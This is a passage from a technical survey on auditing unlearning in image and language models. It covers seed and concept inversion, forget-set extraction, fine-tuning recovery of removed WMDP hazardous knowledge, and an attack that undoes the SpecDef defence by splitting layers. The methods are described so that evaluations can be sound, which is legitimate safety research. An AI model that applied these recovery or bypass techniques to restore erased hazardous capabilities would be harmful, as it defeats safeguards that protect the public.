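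For an auditor, Concept Inversion is the closest equivalent in image models to a universal soft prompt. It uses a single vector that has to work across many pictures and random seeds, so the vector has less room to store any one picture. The auditor needs gradients from the model and a handful of example pictures, and can find the pictures with an image search.

### Solving for the seed

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched the other input, the seed. They compressed a picture, for example of a church, into a grid and ran the deterministic sampler backwards to find the seed that would have produced it. Each backward step needs the denoiser's prediction for the noisier grid that the step is meant to produce, so the algorithm starts with an approximation and refines it several times before moving on. The auditor then runs the unlearned model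 forwards from the recovered seed and compares the result with the original picture.

The result is nearly always a church. But the seed has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it can store the whole picture, and a good match is weak evidence that the model retains any information about churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate this problem with a picture of a church that they cut into small patches and shuffled. They inverted the scrambled picture, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. An image classifier no longer recognised a church in the result, and its score fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. But a looser measure of how well the picture fits the word "church" fell by only 10%, even though no one would expect a model to have learned scrambled churches.

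They therefore also ask how likely the seed is. When a user generates a picture, the numbers in the seed come independently from a standard normal distribution, so for a seed z with n = 16,384 numbers the negative log-likelihood is

NLL(z) = (n / 2) × log(2π) + ½ × (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

Random seeds average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The seed for the intact church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below average, and the seed for the scrambled church scored 23,890, about seven above. The seed needs to resemble the random ones used to train the denoiser, so a lower value isn't always better. For example, a seed of all zeros has the lowest possible value but produces a poor picture.

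These raw values are hard to compare between models, so Rusanovsky and colleagues define a relative distance. They invert a set E of pictures that show the erased concept and a reference set R of ordinary photographs that don't:

relative distance = EMD(NLL of E, NLL of random seeds) / EMD(NLL of R, NLL of random seeds)

EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If erasure has worked, pictures of the concept should need much less typical seeds than ordinary photographs do, and the ratio should be well above 1. A ratio near 1 means pictures of the concept are about as easy to generate as ordinary photographs.

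### What the relative distance measures

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods. When they looked for one seed per picture, the largest ratio was about 2.5, for ESD on parachutes. They consider this low because the seeds for parachutes still overlap with those for ordinary photographs. They conclude that the models remember the concepts, but their results from the same test on the original model make this harder to assess. The table uses their measure of picture quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher means a closer copy).

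| Concept | Copy quality, unlearned models | Copy quality, original | Relative distance, unlearned models | Relative distance, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71 to 28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78 to 2.17 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.33 to 32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77 to 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 to 29.01 | 28.97 | 1.05 to 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 to 1.03 | 0.52 |
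| Van Gogh style | 27.27 to 27.61 | 27.61 | 1.18 to 1.77 | 1.76 |

Erasure made almost no difference to the copies. Rusanovsky and colleagues take the similar distances as a sign that the concept survived, but the test may not depend on knowledge of the concept, because a denoiser that had learned only how natural pictures look in general could copy any of them. A control model trained without churches would separate the two explanations. If it also scored 28.7 decibels and a distance of 2, those scores would not be evidence that a model knows what churches look like.

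The original model's ratios also show that 1 is the wrong benchmark. They are 0.52 for tench and 2.17 for parachutes, so the ratio depends heavily on which pictures are in the two sets. An erasure method called Scissorhands raised the tench ratio to 1.03 and more than doubled the distance between tench seeds and random seeds. A ratio of 1.03 looks like complete failure when judged against 1, but these changes are the clearest sign in the table that an erasure method affected how reachable a concept is. An auditor who uses this measure should compare the unlearned model with the original one.

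The likelihood has another weakness. It depends only on the sum of the squares of the seed's 16,384 numbers, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. A seed that visibly contains the outline of a church can be exactly as "likely" as random noise, although a random generator would almost never produce such a seed. So a normal likelihood doesn't mean that a user might get the seed by chance.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several seeds for the same picture. They started from unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's compressed grid for 3,000 steps until it decoded to the target picture, and then inverted the result. They found at least ten well-separated seeds for every picture they tried, so a developer could not block a picture by blocking one seed. But the original model again gave almost the same spread of seeds, so the number of seeds doesn't measure what erasure left behind.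 Some relative distances were larger in this test, up to 6.57 for ESD on Van Gogh's style, but the original model's ratio there was already 4.89.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, invert pictures with an empty prompt, so that neither the concept's name nor a substitute for it can help, and optimise each step for accuracy. They confirmed that, without further limits, this search could make even a randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing, reproduce the target concept. They found that such false paths run through grids whose energy (roughly, the size of their numbers) is far below what normal denoising would produce. TINA+ penalises these paths, and they report that it suppresses the false reconstructions while still recovering concepts from models treated with twelve erasure methods.

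That is a real improvement, and *VisualErase* (2026) has since tested its new erasure method against TINA+ and six attacks on prompts and embeddings. But a random model is an easy control to pass because it can't denoise anything, whereas a model trained on everything except churches can denoise walls, windows and sky.

### With and without access to the weights

Both searches so far ran on the unlearned model itself. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also tests an attacker who can't search the unlearned model directly, and who instead runs the search on the original Stable Diffusion, which is public, and feeds the result to the unlearned model. The benchmark covers three erasure methods and ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks. One method, Receler, trains the model against adversarial prompts. An object detector counts how often the erased object appears.

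| Input | Where the search ran | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | no search | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | separate prompt attack | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned word | unlearned model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned word | original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned word, noisy example picture | original model | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
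| Inverted seed, empty prompt | unlearned model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted seed, empty prompt | original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted seed, prompt names the object | original model | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

The benefit of access to a model's weights is clearest with the learned words. An outsider testing Receler with words learned on the original model would have found the erased object in 12.4% of pictures, fewer than with its plain name. Words learned on Receler's own weights produced it in 56% of pictures on average, but results varied widely by class. Dogs appeared in 92% and birds in 18%, although plain prompts had produced each in under 3%.

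Adding a little random noise to the example picture made the words from the original model far more effective against ESD and UCE. Weng and colleagues think the noise makes the learned word drift in meaning, which makes it harder to suppress. This fits the idea of an input filter, because a word learned from a clean picture probably lies close to the ordinary name, where the filter is strongest.

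The inverted seeds produced the highest rates, and Weng and colleagues regard them as the most severe vulnerability. As evidence about leftover knowledge, they are probably the weakest result in the table. The example pictures came from the original model, which drew the requested object 96.1% of the time. With an empty prompt and a search on the unlearned model, all three methods gave back between 92.9% and 94.9%, close to the most that a perfect copy of every picture could achieve. A test on which three quite different methods all score near the ceiling can't rank them, and it may simply be copying. Weng and colleagues themselves note that an inverted seed inherently preserves information about the concept. (They also learned a separate word for each picture, which gives each word more chance to store its own picture than the shared words of Pham and colleagues had.)

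Adding the object's name to the prompt lowered the rates in nearly every case, so the erased name still disrupts the drawing when the seed already contains the object. This is expected if these methods mostly act on text.

Weng and colleagues also inverted the pictures with another stand-in, the slightly newer Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rates rose to 89.9% for ESD and 90.5% for Receler but fell to 78.1% for UCE, so the effect of a mismatched stand-in is hard to predict. Weng and colleagues call all the tests on a stand-in "black-box", but the attacker still needs a public model built on the same design and has to insert a vector or a seed into the unlearned model. A service that accepts only text wouldn't allow that, but image-editing and personalisation tools do accept such inputs, so the tests suit them.

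The same researchers propose a defence, IRECE, that locates the object while the model is generating the picture and replaces that part of the grid with fresh noise. For inverted seeds with an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. These lower rates are no evidence that the capability was removed, because IRECE doesn't change the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. An auditor should therefore check whether such a defence was running during a test.

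### Recovering a text from hidden states

In language-model research, "embedding inversion" often refers instead to recovering a text from the vectors that a model computed while processing it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, using the vectors from its last layer.

Their algorithm works through the text one token at a time. It adjusts an input vector until the model's last-layer vector matches the recorded one, then tries the nearest real tokens and accepts the first that also produces a match. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token passages perfectly when it could try up to 2,000 tokens per position, and 97.5% when it could try up to 10,000 and take twice as many steps. An earlier algorithm, SIPIT, recovered all 100 passages in a comparison of the two and ran about 47 times faster than the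 more accurate setting.

The slower method has a built-in check. After choosing each token, it feeds the token through the model and measures the remaining error. By the end of a passage, the total error is about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones, so the person running the method can tell whether the recovery worked without seeing the original text.

Embedding inversion can't test unlearning, because the words it recovers come from the prompt, not from the model's training. It still matters to auditors, because activations they store from a confidential test, or receive from a developer, are about as sensitive as the prompts themselves. The method also doesn't solve the problem of reading a soft prompt as text. A recorded hidden state came from real tokens that inversion can try to recover, but an optimised vector usually has no matching tokens.

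### Finding out what a developer made a model forget

Every search described so far needs a target, but developers don't always disclose what they have removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider can often find out. The method recovers the forgotten questions but not the answers, and it needs only a text interface and a collection of questions that the model was not supposed to forget.

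The method, Targeted Active Search, splits those questions into names and templates such as "Where was [name] born?". It combines them into new questions and scores how much each reply resembles a refusal. It keeps a running estimate of how informative each name and template is, and uses most of its queries on the promising ones. It gives less weight to a template that draws refusals for every name. It uses the last tenth of its queries to ask the same number of questions about each leading candidate.

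Au and colleagues tested three language models, three unlearning methods that make models refuse, and three datasets, including TOFU. When a model had forgotten one entity (or one pair of entities), the search identified it in every run. On TOFU this took 5,000 queries, out of about 804,000 possible combinations of name and template. The search then reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset. Between 32% and 42% of the questions it proposed were false alarms, because it puts a forgotten name into every template and the model also refuses some of the resulting questions that were not in the forget set.

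Models that scored well on the usual tests still revealed which questions they had been made to forget. On a set of questions about relations between pairs of entities, negative preference optimisation left no overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers, yet the search reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten questions. Au and colleagues therefore treat hiding the answer and hiding which question was targeted as separate security properties. For example, an assistant that refuses only when asked whether company A is about to buy company B gives away much of the secret by refusing.

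An auditor can use this search to list likely targets for soft prompts and other tools when the developer won't share the forget set. The search also detects a leak that the audit should report in its own right. It works only if the forgotten names also appear in questions that the model still answers, and if the model's refusals stand out. A model that gave plausible false answers would be harder to detect. When models had forgotten two entities, the search always ranked both at the top but correctly inferred how many there were in only 26 of 36 runs.

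Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, do something similar for image models, but compare weights instead of asking questions. Their tool, TRACER, subtracts the original model's weights from the unlearned model's and looks for words whose internal vectors line up with the change. It picks the word that best explains the change, then the word that best explains what is left, and uses a sharp drop in confidence to estimate how many concepts the developer erased. This takes seconds, even with a large vocabulary, because the tool never generates an image.

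TRACER needs both sets of weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts. An auditor who has these can compare a developer's list of erased concepts with the words the edit affected. If some affected words are missing from the list, the auditor can use Concept Inversion to test whether the model still draws those concepts.

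## Fine-tuning to recover what was removed

In fine-tuning recovery, also called relearning, the auditor briefly trains the unlearned model on a small set of examples and then tests whether the capability has come back.

Fine-tuning is an obvious test for a model with public weights, but it is also useful when users can only send text. Unlearning methods such as RMU leave most of the original weights untouched. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, described fine-tuning in 2023 as adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. A search may not find a prompt that gets around the wrapper, but a few steps of further training can remove it for every prompt at once. Che and colleagues found that this gives a conservative estimate of how well new prompt attacks will work.

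As with soft prompts, recovering the answers through fine-tuning can show that they are still in the weights without showing that a user could extract them.

### Setting up the test

The auditor picks training examples and a learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The auditor then trains the model for a set number of steps and scores it at intervals on questions that were not among the examples. Each of these choices can decide the result.

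Examples from the forget set usually work fastest, but with enough of them the auditor is teaching the subject again. Examples from the retain set, or unrelated text such as Wikipedia articles, are much less likely to teach the answers, so a recovery is stronger evidence that the model still had them. A failure to recover the knowledge with unrelated text is weaker evidence that it is gone. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models treated with methods from the same family as RMU. A small number of samples from the forget set, or on related subjects, completely restored the forgotten knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. An auditor who had tried only unrelated text would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

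In the same experiments, training on samples from one hazardous subject also brought back knowledge of the other. For example, biology samples restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts are unlikely to teach a model how to attack a computer network, so this result is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

The amount of training matters as well. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model hardened against relearning that gave deceptive answers to only 2% or 3% of held-out prompts after training on ten of the original examples of deception. After 25 examples, it did so 88% of the time. Some papers now fine-tune on a fixed number of examples, such as the ten forget-set or 1,000 retain-set examples in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. This makes methods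 easier to compare, but a model can pass such a test and still fail after a little more training.

### The recovery ratio

Raw accuracy after training is hard to compare between models, because they start from different levels and can score points by guessing. A recovery ratio corrects for both:

recovery ratio = (accuracy after training − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A ratio of 0 means the model is guessing, and a ratio of 1 means it does as well as the original model did.

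For the Zephyr model, accuracy on the biology questions was 64.4% before RMU and 29.9% after it, and chance is 25%. Łucki and colleagues brought the unlearned model back to 62.4% by training it on five texts from the forget set:

(62.4 − 25) / (64.4 − 25) = 37.4 / 39.4 ≈ 0.95

Before this training, the ratio was 0.12. Training used each text three times, one text at a time, for a total of 15 updates. Five scientific abstracts can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so even this forget-set result can't be mostly new learning. With ten retain-set texts, the result was 61.6%, a ratio of 0.93. Sampling error can move these ratios by a few hundredths, so the two results are practically the same.

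Łucki and colleagues ran the same test on two other versions of Zephyr. They had applied negative preference optimisation to one and trained the other to refuse questions about hazardous biology, as ordinary safety training does.

| Method | Ratio before training | Five forget-set examples | Ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
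| Refusal training | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

On this test, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, although it is meant to change the model more deeply. Negative preference optimisation looks harder to reverse, but fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the removed capability in all three models.

The ratio is accurate only if the score expected from guessing is set correctly. Guessing can score higher than one would expect from the number of options. On these biology questions, for example, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. In such cases, some of the apparent recovery may come from guessing strategies rather than recovered knowledge.

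### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can't teach a model much, but it may also be too little to reverse a robust unlearning method. Using more examples raises the risk of teaching the model the answers instead of recovering them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to train on hundreds of removed facts without this risk.

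They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of the original model and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. So if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

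Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect facts that give no information about each other. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They split these facts at random into a training set T and a test set V. The developer makes the model unlearn both sets, and an attacker then trains it on T and tests it on V.

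This distinguishes recovering hidden facts from learning them again. If unlearning has only hidden the facts, training on T may uncover V too, because the same method hid both. If unlearning has removed them, the attacker cannot recover V by training on T, however long they train.

Deeb and Roger used Llama-3-8B and four sets of facts, each with 628 questions for training and 157 for testing:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
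- questions from MMLU, grouped into subjects with little in common
- hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, cut from 3,260 to 785 by removing any that were too similar or tested a skill
- the birth years of people with randomly generated names, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, tuning each so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because a model that has forgotten a fact should have forgotten it in every format. The attack used six learning rates and six passes through T. They used the test questions themselves to pick the best result, which slightly inflates the accuracies.

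Every method failed on the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. Retraining brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's, and this held even when unlearning was far more aggressive. In one test of RMU on the historical years, accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but training on T still recovered most of the forgotten years.

Deeb and Roger calculate the 88% by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining both is a good choice, since practice with multiple-choice questions could help either model. But unlike the recovery ratio defined above, their measure doesn't subtract chance. If the original scored 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, their measure would give 88%, while subtracting chance from both would give 83%. With the same original, a model that had lost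 everything and only guessed would still get 31% on their measure.

The design also depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger could check this for the birth years because they had a control model that had not been trained on them. After they trained this control on T, its best score on V was 31.2% (49 of 157 correct). That is a little above chance, but guessing can explain it because it is the highest score from many settings. The facts from pretraining have no such control, so the result for them depends on the researchers' judgement that the facts are unrelated.

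They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birth years while training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten people but stayed at 82% on the people the model was supposed to remember. The unlearning had therefore hidden particular people's birth years, which is harder to undo than a general tendency to withhold them all. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten people back to 83%.

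The method can still miss hidden knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a separate place in the model, uncovering the facts in T might not uncover those in V. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Facts that a model learned recently

Retraining still recovered most of the birth years after RMU, but unlike with the other facts, it recovered less than 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The never-trained control scored 31.2%, which would itself count as a recovery of about 32% if the original model answered nearly all these questions correctly. So these two methods may have removed almost all knowledge of the birth years.

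In an earlier version of the paper, retraining recovered the birth years too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some people appeared in the data more than once with different birth years. When they removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered the birth years.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can reverse. Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove because the model has seen it in many contexts over a much longer training run. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Models also learn about the fictional authors in TOFU, one of the field's usual benchmarks, through fine-tuning, so a method could really remove that knowledge and still fail on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

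### Why one learning rate isn't enough

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences, including nine unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model at up to five learning rates and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the models.

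| Model | Starting accuracy | Steps at 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | over 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | not reported | over 510 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine unlearning methods resisted fine-tuning for 510 steps. TAR's score barely changed, reaching only 30.7%. At the highest rate, all nine failed within 66 steps on average. An auditor who tested only the lowest rate would have reported that seven methods had succeeded.

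The 60% target is higher than the 48.2% the model scored without unlearning, so these counts include some new learning, or practice at the quiz, as well as recovery.

Rosati and colleagues explain resistance to fine-tuning in terms of curvature. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, and if the slope changes too sharply, a large step overshoots and makes the model worse. In the standard theory, the largest safe learning rate is about 1/L, where L is a limit on how sharply the slope can change. A defender can therefore slow training by increasing L.

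Their own method, SpecDef, does this by picking a few layers, multiplying their strongest responses by a large factor α, and inserting extra layers that shrink them by the same factor. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the loss so steep in some directions that ordinary training breaks the model. With α at 10,000, every run on the unlearned model failed at every learning rate they tried. SpecDef was the only method in the study to withstand the full sweep.

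But someone who knows about the defence can undo it. Splitting an altered layer into k layers reduces the factor in each from α to its k-th root. In a test on one altered layer with α set to one billion, adding three layers restored normal training, and the model passed 60% in 30 steps. Rosati and colleagues prove that the same attack works against a broad class of methods that slow training, and that the resources it needs grow in proportion to the size of the model.

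Resistance to fine-tuning isn't evidence that a capability was removed. SpecDef, for example, blocks learning on every subject but deletes nothing and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a developer could apply it to a model with all its hazardous knowledge intact. An auditor can check for this by training the model on a harmless subject it doesn't know. If the model can't learn that subject either, the fine-tuning test can't show whether the hazardous knowledge was removed.

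### Models that are simply broken

A capability may also be hard to recover because unlearning has damaged the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and gave eleven of the resulting models the same amount of retraining. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy each model regained on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

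| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Mainly on the target and related subjects | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, two kinds of negative preference optimisation, direct preference optimisation | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| General damage | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

The models in the top and bottom rows regained almost nothing, for opposite reasons. ATU, RSV and Obliviate had hardly changed the model, so there was nothing to recover. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA had left the model guessing on almost everything.

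To tell these cases apart, Ataee and Triantafillou compare how sensitive the loss is to each weight before and after unlearning. They calculate this sensitivity by squaring the weight's gradient and averaging over a set of texts. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the sensitivities shifted by 11% to 15% in the broken models and by about 2% or less in the models that recovered.

An auditor could usually find the damage with a much simpler test. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose at least a hundredfold on ordinary text in the broken models and stayed nearly the same in the ones that recovered. An auditor can identify the unchanged models by their recovery ratio, which is already close to 1 before retraining. An audit should therefore report the ratio before and after retraining, along with a measure of general competence.

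A damaged model may still contain the knowledge. The model treated with gradient difference regained almost nothing here, but in Rosati and colleagues' tests, a model treated with a method of the same name rose above 60% within 50 steps. The two teams probably differed in how strongly they applied unlearning and how much they retrained. So when a damaged model fails to recover, the auditor learns little about what is in its weights.

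### Models that never learned the material

Relearning is easier to interpret with a model that never had the knowledge. The best-known examples are the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained without about 8% of the original documents. The researchers fine-tuned them on scientific papers about the removed subjects for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), which took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

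Models pretrained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models' results are what we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

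Rosati and colleagues' results look less favourable, since the filtered model passed 60% after only 126 steps at the highest learning rate. But the two studies used different tests. *Deep Ignorance* used a single, slightly lower learning rate and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Rosati and colleagues' target was also above what the unfiltered model could do, since its developers had stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full quiz. The filtered model can't have recovered knowledge that the unfiltered one lacked, so much of its improvement may come from better quiz technique.

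Even 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. The developers of the filtered models think that getting good training data may be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used models trained on filtered data as a baseline. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a hazardous subject. For each model, they looked for the learning rate and schedule that restored medical knowledge with the fewest tokens. They counted knowledge as restored when the model predicted medical papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data. They then divided each model's token count by that of a filtered model of the same size.

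Applying RMU to an already filtered model raised the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to recover the capability by only a third to a half. The paper's own method, which repeatedly pushes the model away from medical text during pretraining, raised it threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. Even so, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, and the largest model trained with the paper's method needed 2.1 million, or 0.01% of its pretraining. Both are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because learning to predict medical prose is much easier than learning the answers to expert questions.

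A side experiment shows that a model's score before retraining is a poor guide to how well it resists retraining. Glarou and Jaggi changed how the optimiser kept its running averages when training the smallest model, which made the model far worse at predicting medical text. Nearly all of this extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The model needed 1.62 times as many retraining tokens as the filtered one, compared with 1.66 times for the version without the optimiser change.

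### Measuring the cost of relearning

Deeb and Roger object that the number of steps to recovery means little by itself, because nobody knows how many steps would indicate removal. A never-trained control can supply the missing comparison. The measure proposed here generalises Glarou and Jaggi's:

relative relearning cost = C(unlearned model) / C(never-trained control)

C is the smallest amount of training, across all the learning rates and kinds of data tried, that brings a model to a fixed score on held-out questions. If the ratio of the unlearned model's C to that of a model never taught the capability is near 0, the unlearned model regains the capability with much less training, so it must have kept something useful. A ratio near 1 means restoring the capability takes about as much training as teaching it from scratch.

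Rosati and colleagues' step counts allow a rough calculation, with the filtered model as the control:

| Model | Fewest steps | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 10 | 0.08 |
| ELM | 20 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 23 | 0.18 |
| TAR | 66 | 0.52 |
| Filtered control | 126 | 1 |

ELM's model started 20 percentage points below the control, a model that had never seen most of the material, yet reached the target about six times faster. TAR did best, but its model still needed only half as much training as the control. These numbers are only illustrative, because the control has a different design from Llama and less general ability, so it may learn any subject more slowly.

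Finding a good control is the main difficulty. It is easy for invented facts, but for real hazardous knowledge someone has to pretrain a second model on filtered data, and filters miss some of the material. If the control already knows part of the subject, it learns the rest sooner, which makes the unlearning look more thorough than it was.

A relative cost near 1 doesn't prove removal either. C reflects only the easiest recovery the auditor found, and someone else may find an easier one. A model protected by SpecDef could score far above 1 while keeping all its knowledge, so the auditor also needs to check that both models learn a harmless subject at a similar speed.

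Fine-tuning on some of the facts (T) and testing on the rest (V), as Deeb and Roger do, gives a more conclusive result. No amount of fine-tuning on T can teach the control V, so any clear recovery of V by the unlearned model shows that it kept some of the facts. This works only for facts that can't be guessed from each other.

The ratio also doesn't show how much training is needed in total. An official deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs that figure too, because a twentyfold increase is only a small obstacle to an attacker if the total is still just two million tokens.

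## Whether the search recovered the capability or supplied it

An auditor who gets an unlearned model to answer again still has to rule out the possibility that the search supplied the answer. Feng and colleagues call this information injection, and they looked for it in both fine-tuning and prompt searches.

### A quiz about people who don't exist

Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of its 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model that came out before TOFU and so had not been trained on these authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, then tested it on questions about other authors. Accuracy on these held-out questions rose significantly, even though knowing where one invented author was born shouldn't help anyone guess where another was born.

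The rise occurred even though Phi-1.5 had nothing to recover. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge, even if they had trained only on the retain set.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU. GPT-4 may have given the fictional authors similar lives, or the wrong options in the quiz may be easy to spot. Practice with the quiz format could also explain part of the rise. The test also depends on keeping all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split, because a random draw of 500 questions would include at least one question on each of roughly 94% of the authors.

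The form of the fine-tuning data can also affect whether a search finds anything. Feng and colleagues tested two models that had unlearned hazardous biology, one using quiz questions and negative preference optimisation, the other using ordinary text and RMU. They fine-tuned each model on retain-set quiz questions and, separately, on retain-set text. Recovery tended to need fewer samples when the fine-tuning data had the same form as the unlearning data. An auditor who doesn't know which form the developer used should try both before reporting that the search found nothing.

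### How much a prompt can carry

Feng and colleagues' argument about prompts concerns the prefix that Łucki and colleagues found, which raised the unlearned Zephyr model's score on the biology quiz from 29.9% to 53.9%. The prefix has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The answer to a four-way question takes two bits. Feng and colleagues round the quiz to 1,300 questions and the score to 55%, and estimate the information needed as

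1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So by their count, the prefix has just enough room for the answers.

Their estimate of what the prefix would need is too high, which makes their argument stronger. Someone who has only 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will also score 55% on average, and 40% of the answers take only 1,040 bits. A better code can do with even less, because it doesn't fix in advance which answers will be right. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can describe data with a given share of errors. For a four-way question with an error rate of 0.45, the minimum is

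2 − H(0.45) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29 bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For 1,300 questions, that makes about 380 bits, which would fit into 26 tokens.

Soft prompts and fine-tuning can hold far more information. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) taught a model new words, such as one that asks for short answers, by training 4,096 numbers per word. It compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. The table assumes 16 bits per number.

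| What the search adjusts | Size | Raw capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Text prefix | 100 tokens | 1,500 bits |
| One soft-prompt vector | 4,096 numbers | 65,536 bits |
| LoRA matrices | 3,407,872 numbers | 54.5 million bits |

No optimiser can use all of this capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measures how much text a frozen model can reproduce from one trained vector, and the most it reports is 1568 tokens. It also subtracts the tokens the model would have predicted correctly without the vector, so that the result counts only what the vector added.

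### Where the answers could have come from

Having room for the answers doesn't mean that a prefix contains them. They also have to reach it from somewhere. Let A be the answers to the questions that the search didn't use, P the prefix, and Z everything that went into the search, such as the tuning questions, the target texts and any other models. The search computes P from Z, so P can't reveal more about A than Z does:

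I(P; A) ≤ I(Z; A)

As before, I is mutual information. This limit holds however long the prefix is.

Łucki and colleagues tuned their prefix on six quiz questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. The answers to those six questions amount to 12 bits. With the prefix, the unlearned model answered about 300 more questions correctly, so almost all of the gain was on questions the search had not used. If the prefix supplied those answers, they must have entered it in some other way.

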